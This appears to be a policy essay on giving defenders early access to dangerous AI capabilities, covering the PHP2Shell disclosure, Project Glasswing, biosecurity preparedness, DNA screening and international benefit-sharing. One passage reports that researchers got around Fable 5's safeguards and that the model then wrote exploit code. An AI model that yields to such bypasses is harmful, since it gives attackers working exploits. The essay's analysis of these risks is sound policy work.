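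In November 2025, AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks a model could reliably complete was doubling every eight months. By February 2026, it had shortened the estimated doubling time to 4.7 months, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded those projections.

Adaptation buffers therefore overlap. A hospital that spent April to December repairing every flaw Mythos could find would be ready for attackers with Mythos, but by then a stronger model could find flaws that Mythos had missed. Some defences, such as disconnecting old systems, requiring a second proof of identity at login and watching the network for intruders, work against flaws that nobody has found yet. These may be a better use of a short buffer than installing the last thousand patches.

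### The PHP flaws of October 2026

Two flaws in PHP, a programming language used by about 70% of websites, tested the later stages of the process. They could let an attacker run code on a web server without logging in. Maintainers had known of some of the underlying bugs since 2024 but thought nobody could exploit them.

The PHP maintainers received the first report of an exploitable flaw on 1 August, and a second team found it independently later that month, according to Lowenstein Sandler's *PHP2Shell* (2026). The Vanguard USA's *PHP2Shell* reports that the security firm Calif had built working attacks with the help of frontier AI, partly through an OpenAI programme for defenders. An AI agent at Wiz, a rival firm, found the flaw in eight hours while checking something else. About 15 people from the competing companies then worked on a fix for weeks without a contract, according to UA.News'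 *AI finds longstanding PHP vulnerability; patch released early*.

The maintainers sent the patches privately to large web hosts and software distributors, so that everyone could update at the same moment. The plan came apart in the last few days. Mynavi News' *PHPの重大脆弱性、情報流出と修正版の先行公開で混乱* (2026) gives the PHP Foundation's account of the leak, and Arghire (2026), in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*, reports the earlier attack attempts. In universal time, the events were:

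1. On 17 October someone tried to use the flaws against one of Amazon's decoy servers.
2. At about 15:00 on 20 October the flaws' reference numbers began to spread online. The PHP team moved the release forward from 22 to 21 October.
3. At about 20:00 that evening Calif accidentally published a video of its attack working.
4. At 07:41 on 21 October Chainguard, a software security company, released patched software more than six hours before the agreed time, which gave attackers a chance to study the repair.
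5. At 14:00 the agreed release time arrived, and everyone else could update.

Part of the leak was an honest mistake. A consultant who posted the reference numbers had heard from a contact that there was no embargo, and the contact had heard it from someone else, according to Tom's Hardware's *Consultant comes clean for sparking worldwide panic*. Chainguard's chief executive, Dan Lorenc, defended the early release by pointing out that the company had consulted other researchers and made the fix available to everyone, not just its customers.

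Attackers made tens of thousands of attempts to exploit the PHP2Shell flaw within 45 minutes of the announcement, and millions soon afterwards. On 23 October more than 34.4 million PHP installations were still vulnerable, according to Root.cz's *Miliony pokusů o zneužití chyby PHP2Shell, úspěšné napadení zatím nikdo nepotvrdil*. Tom's Hardware's *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago* (2026) reports that many owners had no easy way to update because 73% of installations ran versions that the PHP team no longer supported. British authorities took 32 government services offline, largely as a precaution.

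Yet confirmed break-ins were rare. The worst known case involved 24 Palo Alto Networks firewalls, according to Hacktron's *PHP2Shell & October's critical CVEs, two weeks on*. The company had been a Glasswing partner since April, but its firewalls' control pages ran on PHP and so had the same flaws. ITPro's *The PHP incident offers some important lessons for IT leaders* reports that three weeks after the patch, some experts thought people had overestimated the danger, although older break-ins may still come to light.

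Whittaker (2026), in *PHP had a rough week for security, but the pain isn't over yet*, argues that coordinated disclosure largely worked and that defenders were lucky. Both claims seem true. The secret mostly held for 80 days, and large hosts had patches ready. Cloudflare used the warning to add firewall rules about nine hours before the announcement, which protected its customers' sites from known attacks even if the owners had installed nothing. Defenders were lucky that an attacker had to adapt the exploit to each target.

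That difficulty might not protect anyone next time. When Hacktron tested how long the adaptation takes, frontier models finished in hours, while the open models it tried failed. One company's test is limited evidence, but it suggests that many sites stayed safe partly because most attackers did not yet have equally capable tools.

The stages in this case also varied widely in length. An AI agent found the problem in eight hours, and people took a few days to understand it. The patch came 81 days after the first report, within the 90-day convention but four days after the first known attempt to use the flaws. Installation will probably continue for years, and some devices will never get the patch.

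### Objections and replies

Anthropic, a private company, chose which organisations got the first large head start in AI. ARI, an American AI policy group, calls the company's restraint responsible but points out that nothing obliges the next developer to show the same restraint. It wants independent review before release, including a "safety case", in which the developer must set out the evidence that a model is acceptably safe for a particular use. The early choices also left odd gaps. In April the NSA had access to Mythos but the civilian agency CISA did not, according to Axios' *Future of Cybersecurity* (2026).

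The strongest argument for letting a company choose who gets early access is speed. It can call the maintainers of important software the same day, and each week spent reviewing the list shortens the buffer. A small group also leaks less, as the PHP case shows. But neither argument requires the company to make the final decision. It could give immediate access to organisations that meet published criteria, and a public body such as CISA could then check the list and add any the company missed. The trusted-partner clause in the American order of June 2026 lets the government help choose, but only for developers who volunteer.

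A related worry is that companies have a commercial interest in defensive deployment. Amazon, Google and Microsoft were Glasswing partners and also sell access to Mythos Preview through their cloud services. CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks compete with security firms that did not get the model. While the White House was still negotiating over access to Mythos, OpenAI was offering its own cyber model to governments in the US and abroad.

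Including the companies that run much of the world's software helps protect their customers, even if the developer gains commercially. But commercial gain may distort what the developer pays for. Anthropic's contribution is $100 million in credits and only $4 million in donations, although the main constraint is a shortage of people. The PHP Foundation, for example, has one full-time employee and 14 part-time contractors. Partners can use the credits to find flaws and write patches, but credits can't pay volunteers to review those patches.

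The most damaging objection is that a head start achieves little if the flaws go unrepaired. It may even do harm, because a list of thousands of unrepaired flaws would be very useful to anyone who stole it. Supporters of the programme can reply that attackers would eventually have found many of these flaws anyway, and that code owners with staff repair flaws quickly. Companies using Claude Security, a tool built on one of Anthropic's publicly available models, patched more than 2,100 flaws in its first three weeks, mostly in their own code.

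This reply works for large companies, but the objection about volunteers still stands. A developer could help volunteers more by sending fewer reports, starting with the flaws that attackers are most likely to use, and by attaching a tested patch to each report. It could also pay maintainers to review the patches, and warn firewall companies early so that sites have some protection while they wait. If nobody maintains the software, its owners can only replace it or take it offline. In October, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre advised owners of unpatched systems to consider this, according to Help Net Security's *PHP2Shell* (2026).

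## Giving defenders a head start: biological threats

Project Glasswing dealt with existing flaws in software that usually had someone to repair it. A company whose AI model has dangerous biological capabilities has a harder problem, because nobody can vaccinate people against a virus that does not exist yet. Biosecurity therefore relies heavily on preparing before anyone knows what the next threat will be.

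Biology is the main precedent for defensive deployment, since nuclear governance offers little guidance on it. Shelters protect some people from fallout and iodine tablets protect the thyroid gland, but nothing comparable to a software patch stops a bomb from destroying a city, so governments have concentrated on prevention and deterrence.

### Preparing for an unknown disease

The simplest preparation is a stockpile. The United States holds enough smallpox vaccine for its whole population, which can still prevent illness if people get it within a few days of exposure. But stockpiles cover only the threats someone thought of, and they expire. When mpox, a relative of smallpox, spread around the world in 2022, the United States had already let about 20 million doses of a newer smallpox vaccine expire.

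Vaccinating people in advance is also difficult. In 2003 the US government hoped to vaccinate about 500,000 health workers against smallpox, but only about 40,000 accepted. The vaccine had real side effects, and the disease had been gone for 25 years.

Prototype vaccines help prepare for a wider range of viruses, because vaccines against related viruses can often share a design. Scientists studying MERS, a coronavirus discovered in 2012, learned how to hold the virus's spike protein in the shape that produces the best immune response. They reused the technique for COVID-19 vaccines in 2020.

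Chinese scientists published the genetic sequence of the COVID-19 virus on 11 January 2020. Britain authorised the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine, the first with results from a large trial, on 2 December, 326 days later. Design took very little of this time. Moderna finalised the design of its own vaccine within two days of seeing the sequence and gave a volunteer the first dose on 16 March. Testing and expanding production took most of the remaining time.

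The 100 Days Mission aims to have a vaccine ready for authorisation within 100 days of identifying a pandemic threat. The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI), which funds vaccine development, proposed it in 2021, and the G7 countries endorsed it. The mission depends mainly on testing prototype vaccines in people before a threat appears and on keeping trial sites and factories ready, because faster design would save only a few days.

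That work is far from finished. *OpenAI launches Rosalind Biodefense, offers federal agencies early access* (Buntz, 2026) reports that the Bundibugyo strain of Ebola had no licensed vaccine when the WHO declared an emergency over an outbreak in May 2026. Scientists had known of the strain since 2007, and a vaccine against a close relative had been on the market for years.

Surveillance can help health agencies respond to an outbreak sooner. They can search sewage or samples from travellers for unusual genetic sequences, without waiting for doctors to notice a pattern of illness. If infections double every five days, an agency that detects an outbreak 20 days earlier can start responding when there are one-sixteenth as many infections.

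Masks, air filters and germ-killing ultraviolet lamps work against almost any airborne disease, including one nobody has seen before. General network defences similarly work against undiscovered software flaws. A country with enough masks can hand them out quickly, but installing filters and lamps in offices, schools and hospitals would take years.

### Two clocks

| | Software flaw | New pathogen |
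|---|---|---|
| What an attacker needs | A computer and a working exploit | Materials, equipment and laboratory skill |
| When defenders learn what to repair | Before an attack, if they find the flaw first | Usually after people fall ill |
| Time to produce the repair | Days to months | 326 days for COVID-19; the goal is 100 |
| Who must receive it | Owners of the affected machines | Much of the world's population |

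Biological attackers take longer to get started, which gives defenders some extra time. Suppose that a dangerous ability reaches open-weight models after four months and that an attacker then needs eight months in a laboratory. Defenders would have a year, which is longer than the first COVID-19 vaccine took. They could use that year to improve prototype vaccines, surveillance and stockpiles, but work on a specific vaccine could start only once someone identified the pathogen.

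Vaccines also have to reach people after they are authorised. A year after Britain authorised its first COVID-19 vaccine, more than half of the world's people had received at least one dose of a COVID-19 vaccine, but fewer than one in ten people in low-income countries had.

### How much AI helps in the laboratory

How long an attacker needs depends partly on how much AI helps people with little laboratory experience. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman et al., 2026) tested this with 153 novices, most of them undergraduates. The study randomly assigned 77 to use leading AI models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The models ran without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. Over eight weeks, participants worked without human guidance on laboratory tasks that stood in for the steps of producing a virus. Four people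 in the AI group (5.2%) completed the core tasks, compared with five in the internet-only group (6.6%).

This is only weak evidence that AI does not help, because so few people finished that the trial would probably have missed even a real doubling of the success rate. The AI group did better on four of the five tasks, and when the tasks were pooled, the estimated benefit was about 1.4-fold, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. Still, the models were hardly transformative, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

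AI helps novices much more with problems they can solve on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), access to AI raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. The study calls this 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure is an odds ratio, and accuracy itself rose to about three and a half times its original level. On one virology test, novices with AI scored 28%, compared with 22% for experts, according to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*. The latest models scored 55% to 61% on their own, so the novices seem to have used only part of the AI's ability.

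Researchers disagree about why the advantage shrinks in a real laboratory. In *Tacit Knowledge*, Olvera compares biology to plumbing or surgery, which people learn by practicing beside someone experienced. On this view, improving written advice changes little. Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) reply in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* that the simplest route to misuse requires only basic laboratory skills.

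The trial's own records give some support to Jia and her colleagues. Hong and colleagues had counted 56 people in the AI group as requesting the right materials for one task. Only 12 of them (21%) eventually succeeded, which suggested that most of the others lacked practical skill. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, went through the participants' notebooks and found that only 29 had used both the right materials and the right method, which raises the success rate to 41%. The models had often given wrong advice, and Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of those mistakes.

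The 29 may have been unusually capable, so 41% could overstate how easy the practical work is. But the finding matters because better models remove the barrier of wrong advice, though not a lack of practice. A repeat of the trial with 2026 models would probably show a larger effect. It might also be worth recruiting people with some university training in biology. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) suggests that they may gain more than novices because they ask better questions and can judge the answers.

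### SecureBio's proposal

SecureBio, a non-profit that designs biology tests for AI models, expects dangerous biological ability to appear gradually. Its *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* contrasts this with cybersecurity, where a model can find a flaw, write an exploit and use it entirely on a computer. In biology, a person still has to do physical work, and each new model may help a little more with a different part of it. SecureBio therefore describes a "spectrum of uplift" with no single clear threshold.

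Officials may then get no unmistakable signal that they should act, and may improvise when they finally do. SecureBio points to the release of Anthropic's Fable model, when the Commerce Department reportedly gave the company 90 minutes to bar foreign nationals from using it. SecureBio wants three things in place before something similar happens in biology:

- Independent evaluators would get proper access to frontier models. The government would require biological tests of any model it buys or uses, and would give some protection from lawsuits to developers who submit to testing and deal with the risks it reveals.
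- Evaluators would use standard tests, so that a score means the same thing for different models and in different years.
- A national system would keep advanced biological abilities from unverified users by default, instead of leaving each company to decide.

SecureBio makes such tests and would probably benefit if governments required them, but the case for standard tests is still strong because the companies' biological thresholds differ so much. A more serious problem is that SecureBio's index of biological ability combines scores from structured tests of AI models, and the trial by Hong and colleagues suggests that such scores can rise well before novices do much better in a laboratory.

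SecureBio's plan would help officials judge how serious the risk is and limit who can use the models, but it too would produce no vaccines or filters, so countries would still have to prepare their defences. If ability increases gradually, there may be no obvious day to start, whereas there was one with Mythos. Governments could instead tie preparations to several levels of ability, for example by expanding surveillance at one level and ordering more protective equipment at the next.

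### Screening orders for synthetic DNA

Laboratories can order custom DNA from specialist companies or make it on a benchtop machine. Either way, a design on a computer becomes a physical substance, which gives defenders a chance to intervene. Many suppliers already compare orders with known dangerous sequences and check who the customer is.

Screening is also the part of biosecurity that works most like software security. Chan and colleagues describe how researchers used AI design tools to produce variants of dangerous proteins that existing screening did not reliably detect. The researchers disclosed the problem responsibly, and revised screening methods caught far more of the variants. Such an update only has to reach the companies that make DNA, rather than billions of people.

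Until recently, screening in the United States was mostly voluntary. On 5 November 2026 the White House issued a stricter policy, which takes full effect in October 2027. According to NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, anyone who receives federal life sciences funding must buy synthetic DNA and benchtop machines from certified suppliers. Those suppliers must:

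- screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides, the units of DNA, with software that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified
- verify their customers and report suspicious orders
- keep records for at least eight years

New benchtop machines must run only jobs that approved screening software has authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use. Violators can lose federal funding for up to five years, and one researcher's violation can count against a whole institution.

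The policy does not cover privately funded laboratories, or suppliers that sell only to them. In *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese report on the policy, the biosecurity expert Gigi Gronvall points out that the policy also leaves older benchtop machines in use. In the same report, Kevin Esvelt of MIT warns that someone could split an order among several suppliers, none of which would see all of it. Drew Endy of Stanford calls the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress but doubts that NIST will get the money to do its part.

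Only Congress can extend the duty to everyone, and it has not yet done so. One bill, S. 3741, would have the Commerce Department require gene synthesis companies to screen all orders and customers, according to National Law Review's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework* (2026). NTI wants Congress to merge it with a similar House bill. The industry largely supports a legal duty. Gammack, who heads a DNA supplier, writes in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System* that companies that skip screening can win orders from those that screen. The leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed a letter supporting mandatory screening, according to FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026).

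Hopkins (2026) argues in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* that an American law may also lead companies abroad to adopt screening, without any treaty, so that they can keep selling to American customers. But suppliers with no American customers would not have this incentive.

### What a company could hand over, and to whom

A company with a dangerous biological model would have to give different help to several groups, because biodefense has no equivalent of software maintainers, who can be given the details of a flaw and asked to fix it.

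Makers of DNA screening software can probably do the most with a few months' warning. Before release, an AI company could test whether its model can design dangerous sequences that the software misses, and privately send those sequences to the makers. Two screening organisations, SecureDNA and Fourth Eon, are already partners in OpenAI's biodefence programme, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is giving away its life sciences AI model*.

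Vaccine developers need access for longer. Under the same programme, which began in May 2026, OpenAI gives access to GPT-Rosalind, its biology model, to vetted developers and selected American and allied agencies. Buntz reports that CEPI is using it for the 100 Days Mission, including work on the Bundibugyo outbreak, and that Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory is using it to design and evaluate treatments and other countermeasures. This is access for trusted users rather than a head start before a planned public release, but it suits work that takes years.

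A company could also tell a few government officials which kinds of pathogen its model helps with most, so they can decide which prototypes and stockpiles to fund first. It should not send a detailed list to vaccine developers in general, because no patch would make that list harmless. Hospitals and local health agencies need only a general warning, early enough for them to check their supplies and watch for unusual illness.

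Most of this work needs funding that model access does not provide. The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *Great Britain*, which reprints a British government announcement, describes a new AI Biosecurity Lab backed by £100 million of public money and up to £200 million in computing, model credits, access and technical support committed by OpenAI and Anthropic. The government is spending another £65 million on surveillance and medical countermeasures, according to Eastern Eye's *UK to spend £100m on AI biosecurity lab amid rising threat concerns*. Credits may help scientists choose a better vaccine candidate, but they cannot pay trial volunteers or keep a factory on standby, and trials and manufacturing were the slow stages in 2020.

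Some biological AI tools give defenders no head start. Chan and colleagues cite a survey of 1,107 AI tools for biology that included detailed assessments of 57 of the most advanced. Of the tools classed as potentially dangerous, 61.5% were fully open-source, so defences against their misuse have to exist before developers publish the tools.

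## Sharing access and benefits in return for cooperation

Early access to a model or a vaccine protects whoever gets it, so it can be offered in exchange for cooperation. Governments more readily accept inspectors and share awkward information when they get something in return, and parts of the nuclear and health regimes depend on such exchanges.

Countries with frontier AI could offer others patches, warnings about dangerous abilities, supervised use of a restricted model, a part in testing new models, or the chips to build their own models. Belfield proposes a "Secure Chips Agreement" based on the NPT rule that members may export nuclear material and equipment only to states that comply with IAEA safeguards. Members of the chip agreement would sell large quantities of the most advanced AI chips only to states that met the safeguards of an international AI agency. *International Agreements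 on AI Safety* (2025) also suggests sharing AI technology to attract states that are not at the frontier.

In return, those states could crack down on chip smuggling, report AI incidents on their networks, turn away developers seeking to train models under light regulation, and refrain from building rival models. The United States needs few of the benefits on offer. China has strong models but lacks free access to the best chips, so Belfield's offer might interest it, although the United States restricts those chips largely to stay ahead of China.

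### The exchange in the Non-Proliferation Treaty

The NPT offers states that forgo nuclear weapons two things in return: access to peaceful nuclear technology, and a commitment by the treaty's members, above all the five nuclear-weapon states, to negotiate in good faith on disarmament.

The IAEA has largely delivered the peaceful nuclear technology promised under the Non-Proliferation Treaty. It helps about 150 countries with work such as radiotherapy and crop breeding. But in 2008 the Nuclear Suppliers Group agreed to allow nuclear trade with India, which had tested nuclear weapons and never joined the treaty. This gave India much of the access that other countries had given up nuclear weapons to get.

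The disarmament promise has caused more resentment, partly because it has no deadline, target or penalty. The world's stock of warheads fell from about 70,000 in the mid-1980s to 12,241 in January 2025, a Stockholm International Peace Research Institute figure cited in Geo News' *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations* (2026). But the last treaty limiting the American and Russian arsenals expired in February 2026, and some nuclear-armed states are adding warheads.

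In 1995, when the treaty's original 25-year term ended, states without nuclear weapons also gave up their best means of pressing for more by agreeing to extend it indefinitely. In return, they received further promises, including a ban on nuclear tests and work towards a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction. The test ban treaty has still not entered into force, and the Middle Eastern zone does not exist.

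In May 2026 the five-yearly review of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty ended without agreement for the third time in a row. The immediate cause was apparently that the United States insisted on mentioning Iran's nuclear programme, according to the Arms Control Association's *States Reaffirm Importance of Nonproliferation Treaty, But U.S.-Iran Dispute Blocks Consensus Outcome* (2026), which also blames the five nuclear-weapon states for refusing to compromise. UN News' *Review of landmark nuclear treaty breaks up without consensus* (2026) quotes a speaker who called it "simply wrong" to expect other states to keep their non-proliferation promises if the nuclear powers neglect disarmament.

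Even so, North Korea is the only member to have announced its withdrawal. Most countries are safer if their neighbours have no nuclear weapons, and this is probably a stronger reason to stay in the treaty than access to reactors or promises of disarmament. An AI agreement would offer less of this security, because a country whose neighbours all agree not to train large models is still exposed to criminals using models from elsewhere. The benefits would therefore matter more, and promising them for later would be risky. An AI agency could instead renew each country's access to models every year, when it inspects that country.

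### Indonesia's virus samples

For decades, national laboratories sent influenza samples to a WHO network free of charge, and the network passed suitable strains to vaccine makers. By early 2007, H5N1 bird flu had killed more people in Indonesia than anywhere else, and an Australian company had used an Indonesian strain to develop a vaccine. Rich countries had already reserved much of the world's limited vaccine production capacity, so Indonesians were unlikely to get a vaccine made from Indonesian samples. The country's health minister, Siti Fadilah Supari, stopped sending samples and claimed national sovereignty over viruses found in Indonesia.

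Critics replied that Indonesia's refusal to share samples endangered everyone, including Indonesians, because the WHO's laboratories needed the samples to see whether the virus was becoming more dangerous. They were right about the risk, but Indonesia had received nothing in return while it cooperated, and governments started negotiating seriously about vaccines only after it refused.

The result, in 2011, was the Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework. A company that wants samples of potentially pandemic flu viruses signs a binding contract with the WHO. A vaccine maker must choose at least two commitments from a list, such as:

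- donating at least 10% of its pandemic vaccine as it comes off the production line
- reserving at least 10% for the WHO to buy at affordable prices
- licensing its technology to manufacturers in developing countries

Companies that use the network also contribute about $28 million a year between them, a sum based on half of the network's running costs.

Because companies sign the contracts before an emergency, the WHO does not have to rely on their generosity during one. But a contract with a company cannot stop its government from blocking exports. In spring 2021 India largely halted exports of COVID-19 vaccines during its own outbreak, and deliveries to poorer countries fell far behind schedule. No flu pandemic has yet tested the 2011 contracts.

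Technology has also widened a gap in the framework. Its duties apply to those who receive physical samples, but a company can now download a virus's genetic sequence and start designing a vaccine without receiving a sample.

### The missing annex of the Pandemic Agreement

After COVID-19, governments wanted a similar exchange for other dangerous pathogens. WHO members adopted the Pandemic Agreement in May 2025 but postponed its hardest part, an annex on "pathogen access and benefit-sharing". Countries cannot sign or ratify the agreement until they finish the annex (WHO, 2026).

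The agreement already requires participating manufacturers to give the WHO rapid access to 20% of their production in real time during a pandemic emergency, including 10% as a donation, according to Medicines Law & Policy's *World Health Organization Members ask for more time* (2026). The real-time requirement stops companies from serving richer customers first. A company that makes 100 million doses in a month would set aside 20 million of that month's doses, 10 million of them free.

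Governments disagree about what a company must sign before it sees a pathogen's sequence. Developed countries want to allow anonymous access. Hindustan Times' *No consensus among WHO member states on pathogen Access and Benefit Sharing* reports the objection that nobody could then enforce benefit-sharing, because the WHO would not know who had used the data. The EU has informally suggested two routes to the data, one open and one only for users who accept binding duties. Developing countries see the open route as a way to opt out of sharing benefits.

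*Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks* (Cullinan, 2026) describes the African countries' alternative, a "federated model" in which pathogen samples and data would stay with the country or region that supplied them. Manufacturers would need a data agreement with the supplier and a benefit-sharing contract with the WHO.

The best argument for open access is speed, since Moderna could start designing its COVID-19 vaccine as soon as the sequence was online. Large manufacturers could sign contracts in advance, as they do for influenza, and lose little time. Contracts are most likely to delay university researchers and small companies that nobody expected to need the data.

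Some negotiators also argue that manufacturers will get the sequences somehow. Pakistan, speaking for its region, replied that having data available somewhere is not the same as having timely, lawful and traceable access to it, and that countries share more quickly when they know what they will get in return. Indonesia's behaviour in 2007 supports the second point. But side deals weaken the suppliers' position. The United States left the WHO in January 2026 and is making its own arrangements with some African countries, which could let pathogen data bypass the WHO system.

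In late April 2026 the draft annex still had 450 pairs of brackets around disputed wording. A ninth round of talks ended on 13 November with "significant progress" but no finished text, according to Boursorama's *Des "progrès" en vue de finaliser l'accord de l'OMS sur les pandémies* (2026). Negotiators plan three more rounds between January and March and aim to finish by May 2027.

### Where early AI access went

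AI has no equivalent of these contracts, and early access has mostly gone to organisations in allied and wealthy countries. Anthropic's Project Glasswing began with selected organisations in the United States and Britain, according to NDTV Profit's *India Gets Access To Mythos AI Model As Anthropic Expands Project Glasswing*. In June, Anthropic added roughly 150 organisations based in more than 15 countries.

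Free Press Journal's *Few Indian Entities Get Access To Anthropic's Mythos AI Model* names fourteen countries in the expansion: India, Japan, South Korea, Australia, New Zealand, Canada and eight in Western Europe. None is in Africa, Latin America or South-East Asia, and India is the only one that is not rich. Fewer than ten Indian organisations received access, after the country's IT ministry and software industry body held meetings to ask for it.

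Glasswing partners must meet security standards, but Anthropic does not ask their governments to accept inspections, adopt capability thresholds or report incidents. The programme therefore protects some important software without securing much cooperation between states. A company could hardly demand these commitments by itself, but the American government could, since it has shown that it can control who gets the models.

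### The June 2026 shutdown

On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of a new model. The public got Fable 5, which had strong safeguards, and a small number of Glasswing partners got Mythos 5, which had fewer. Three days later an American export-control directive barred all foreign nationals from using either, inside or outside the United States. Anthropic noted in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the ban included its own foreign employees. The company could not check users' nationality in real time, so it turned both models off for everyone, including Americans.

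The directive followed a report by Amazon researchers who had got around Fable 5's safeguards. The model had identified several software flaws and, in one case, had written code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that less capable models, including Kimi K2.7 from a Chinese company, could find the same flaws. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this conclusion. If the conclusion is right, though, the directive denied foreigners a capability they could get from a Chinese model.

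The government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June. It lifted the controls on 30 June, after 18 days, and Fable 5 was available to everyone again the next day. By then Anthropic had added a filter against the reported technique. It had also promised officials expanded early access to new models, quick warnings about serious ways around its safeguards, and computing power for government research. Anthropic gave access and information in exchange for permission to sell, but foreign governments had no part in the arrangement.

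Anthropic offered the EU access to Mythos in early June after weeks of negotiation, but the EU lost it within days, according to Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). Britain asked for an exemption, and City AM's *Trump to reject UK plea over Anthropic ban* reported that the White House was about to refuse. Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026) points out that the Commerce Department can still withdraw access whenever it thinks fit.

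### The block on Britain's testers

The AI Security Institute had more to offer than most foreign bodies, because its tests help American companies find weaknesses in their own models. Even so, Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without first giving it to the institute. The institute's director told a parliamentary committee that no organisation outside the United States had the model, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*.

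Later that month the White House reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold further models from the British until American officials had reviewed them. A senior American official said the companies were American and the policy applied to every new frontier model. A government may reasonably want to see a dangerous model before other countries do. But the institute is much better funded than its American counterpart, so excluding it delayed test results that American officials could have used.

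The United States reversed the policy in October after British lobbying. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* reports that Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, announced that the institute was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Asked whether the arrangement would last, Narayan said that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". The institute's access rests on voluntary agreements with the companies, whereas a vaccine maker that signs a WHO contract has a legal duty to deliver.

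### A small circle or a wide one

A small group of trusted defenders is quick and less likely to leak, and it can also protect people outside the group because much of the world runs the same software. When Mozilla repairs Firefox, users in Nairobi and New York get the same patch. Anthropic chose many of its partners for this reason.

Sharing benefits through shared software does nothing for a tax system that a government wrote for itself, or for a local bank's own app. Modern Diplomacy's *Claude Mythos and the Global South’s AI Governance Dilemma* (2026) argues that excluded countries must manage the effects of decisions by laboratories, vendors and security coalitions they never joined. These countries also have little reason to report incidents to those coalitions or enforce their rules.

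How much a wider circle adds to the danger depends on what its members receive.

| What a country could receive | Main risk to the giver | Can the giver take it back? |
|---|---|---|
| Warnings and patches | Attackers learn where to look | No |
| Supervised use of a model | A user misuses it | Yes, at once |
| Advanced chips | Resale, or training a rival model | No, but it can stop future deliveries |
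| Model weights | Theft and unlimited copying | No |

The risk of leaks is a strong reason not to share model weights or details of unrepaired flaws, but a weaker reason to refuse supervised use, because the company can monitor what a foreign agency does and end its access. National cybersecurity agencies in many more countries could scan their own governments' systems under supervision, in return for reporting incidents and securing their accounts. Vetting these agencies would take time, so they could start in the weeks after the first partners. Anthropic expects that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers will eventually need the most advanced defensive tools.

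The ability to withdraw access gives the supplier continuing influence, but it makes the benefit less valuable to the recipient. A government that could lose a model overnight will hesitate to build its defences around it or give up much in return, and may decide to build its own model. An executive at Cohere, a Canadian AI company that would profit if governments looked for alternatives, told Axios that governments plan to work with the American system where they can and "build around what we can't".

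Nuclear history gives this worry some support. The United States cut off most nuclear cooperation with Britain in 1946, despite their wartime partnership, and the following January British ministers decided to build a bomb. They also wanted the status of having one, so they might have built it anyway. The two countries resumed close cooperation in 1958, after Britain had become a nuclear power.

Since 2019 the IAEA has kept a reserve of low-enriched uranium in Kazakhstan. A country that meets its safeguards obligations can buy from the reserve if its normal supplier cuts it off for political reasons. This is meant to give countries less reason to build their own enrichment plants. For AI, an international body might run a restricted model on its own servers and keep it available to eligible defenders during a dispute. The US government would have to allow the weights to leave American control.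 The body would also need a new model every few months, whereas stored uranium stays useful for decades.

### What open weights do to the exchange

An open-weight model gives a country defensive tools that no foreign government can switch off. Chatham House notes that some countries already prefer China's open models. A government that watched the June shutdown may well see a slightly weaker model on its own servers as the safer choice.

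Open model releases weaken the case for limiting access to a small group, because the group's advantage lasts only until an open model catches up. In the AI Security Institute's cyber tests, that took about four to seven months. Open releases also make offering access to many countries a less useful way to gain their cooperation. A country that can download a model has less reason to accept inspections in exchange for one, just as a company that can download a virus's sequence has less reason to promise vaccines in exchange for it. Criminals get an open model on the same day as defenders, so its release widens access without giving defenders a head start.

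An agreement could still offer countries benefits they cannot get by downloading an open model. Restricted models remain months ahead of open ones, and that lead is valuable to defenders who know how to use it. Large models also need expensive chips to run, and a health ministry with two security engineers cannot check thousands of reported flaws, whichever model finds them. Many poorer countries may therefore find computing time and trained staff more attractive than a place on Anthropic's list.

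## Agreements and institutions between states

Offers of chips, patches or supervised access may persuade a government to negotiate, but it still has to decide how much freedom to give up. Coordination between states comes in four degrees, each requiring governments to give up more than the one before.

| Degree | Nuclear example | Biological example | Frontier AI at the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
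| Exchanging warnings | The 1986 convention on accidents | The IHR | A US–China channel for AI incidents |
| Setting common standards | The 1994 Convention on Nuclear Safety, whose members review each other's reactor safety | The WHO's laboratory biosafety manual | Some sharing of testing methods between governments |
| Limiting an activity | The NPT | The BWC | Nothing |
| International ownership | The Baruch Plan of 1946, which failed | Nothing close; the WHO inspects the last known smallpox stocks, in one American and one Russian laboratory | Nothing |

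A government that issues a warning gives up some secrecy and perhaps suffers some embarrassment. A common standard also restricts how it regulates its own industry. Under a limit, each state gives up something that a rival might secretly keep doing, so each wants proof that the other is complying. Under international ownership, states hand the dangerous part of the technology to a shared body.

States need not start with the easiest form of coordination. In the nuclear case, they attempted the hardest form in 1946, agreed on limits in 1968, and adopted a general duty to warn of accidents only in 1986.

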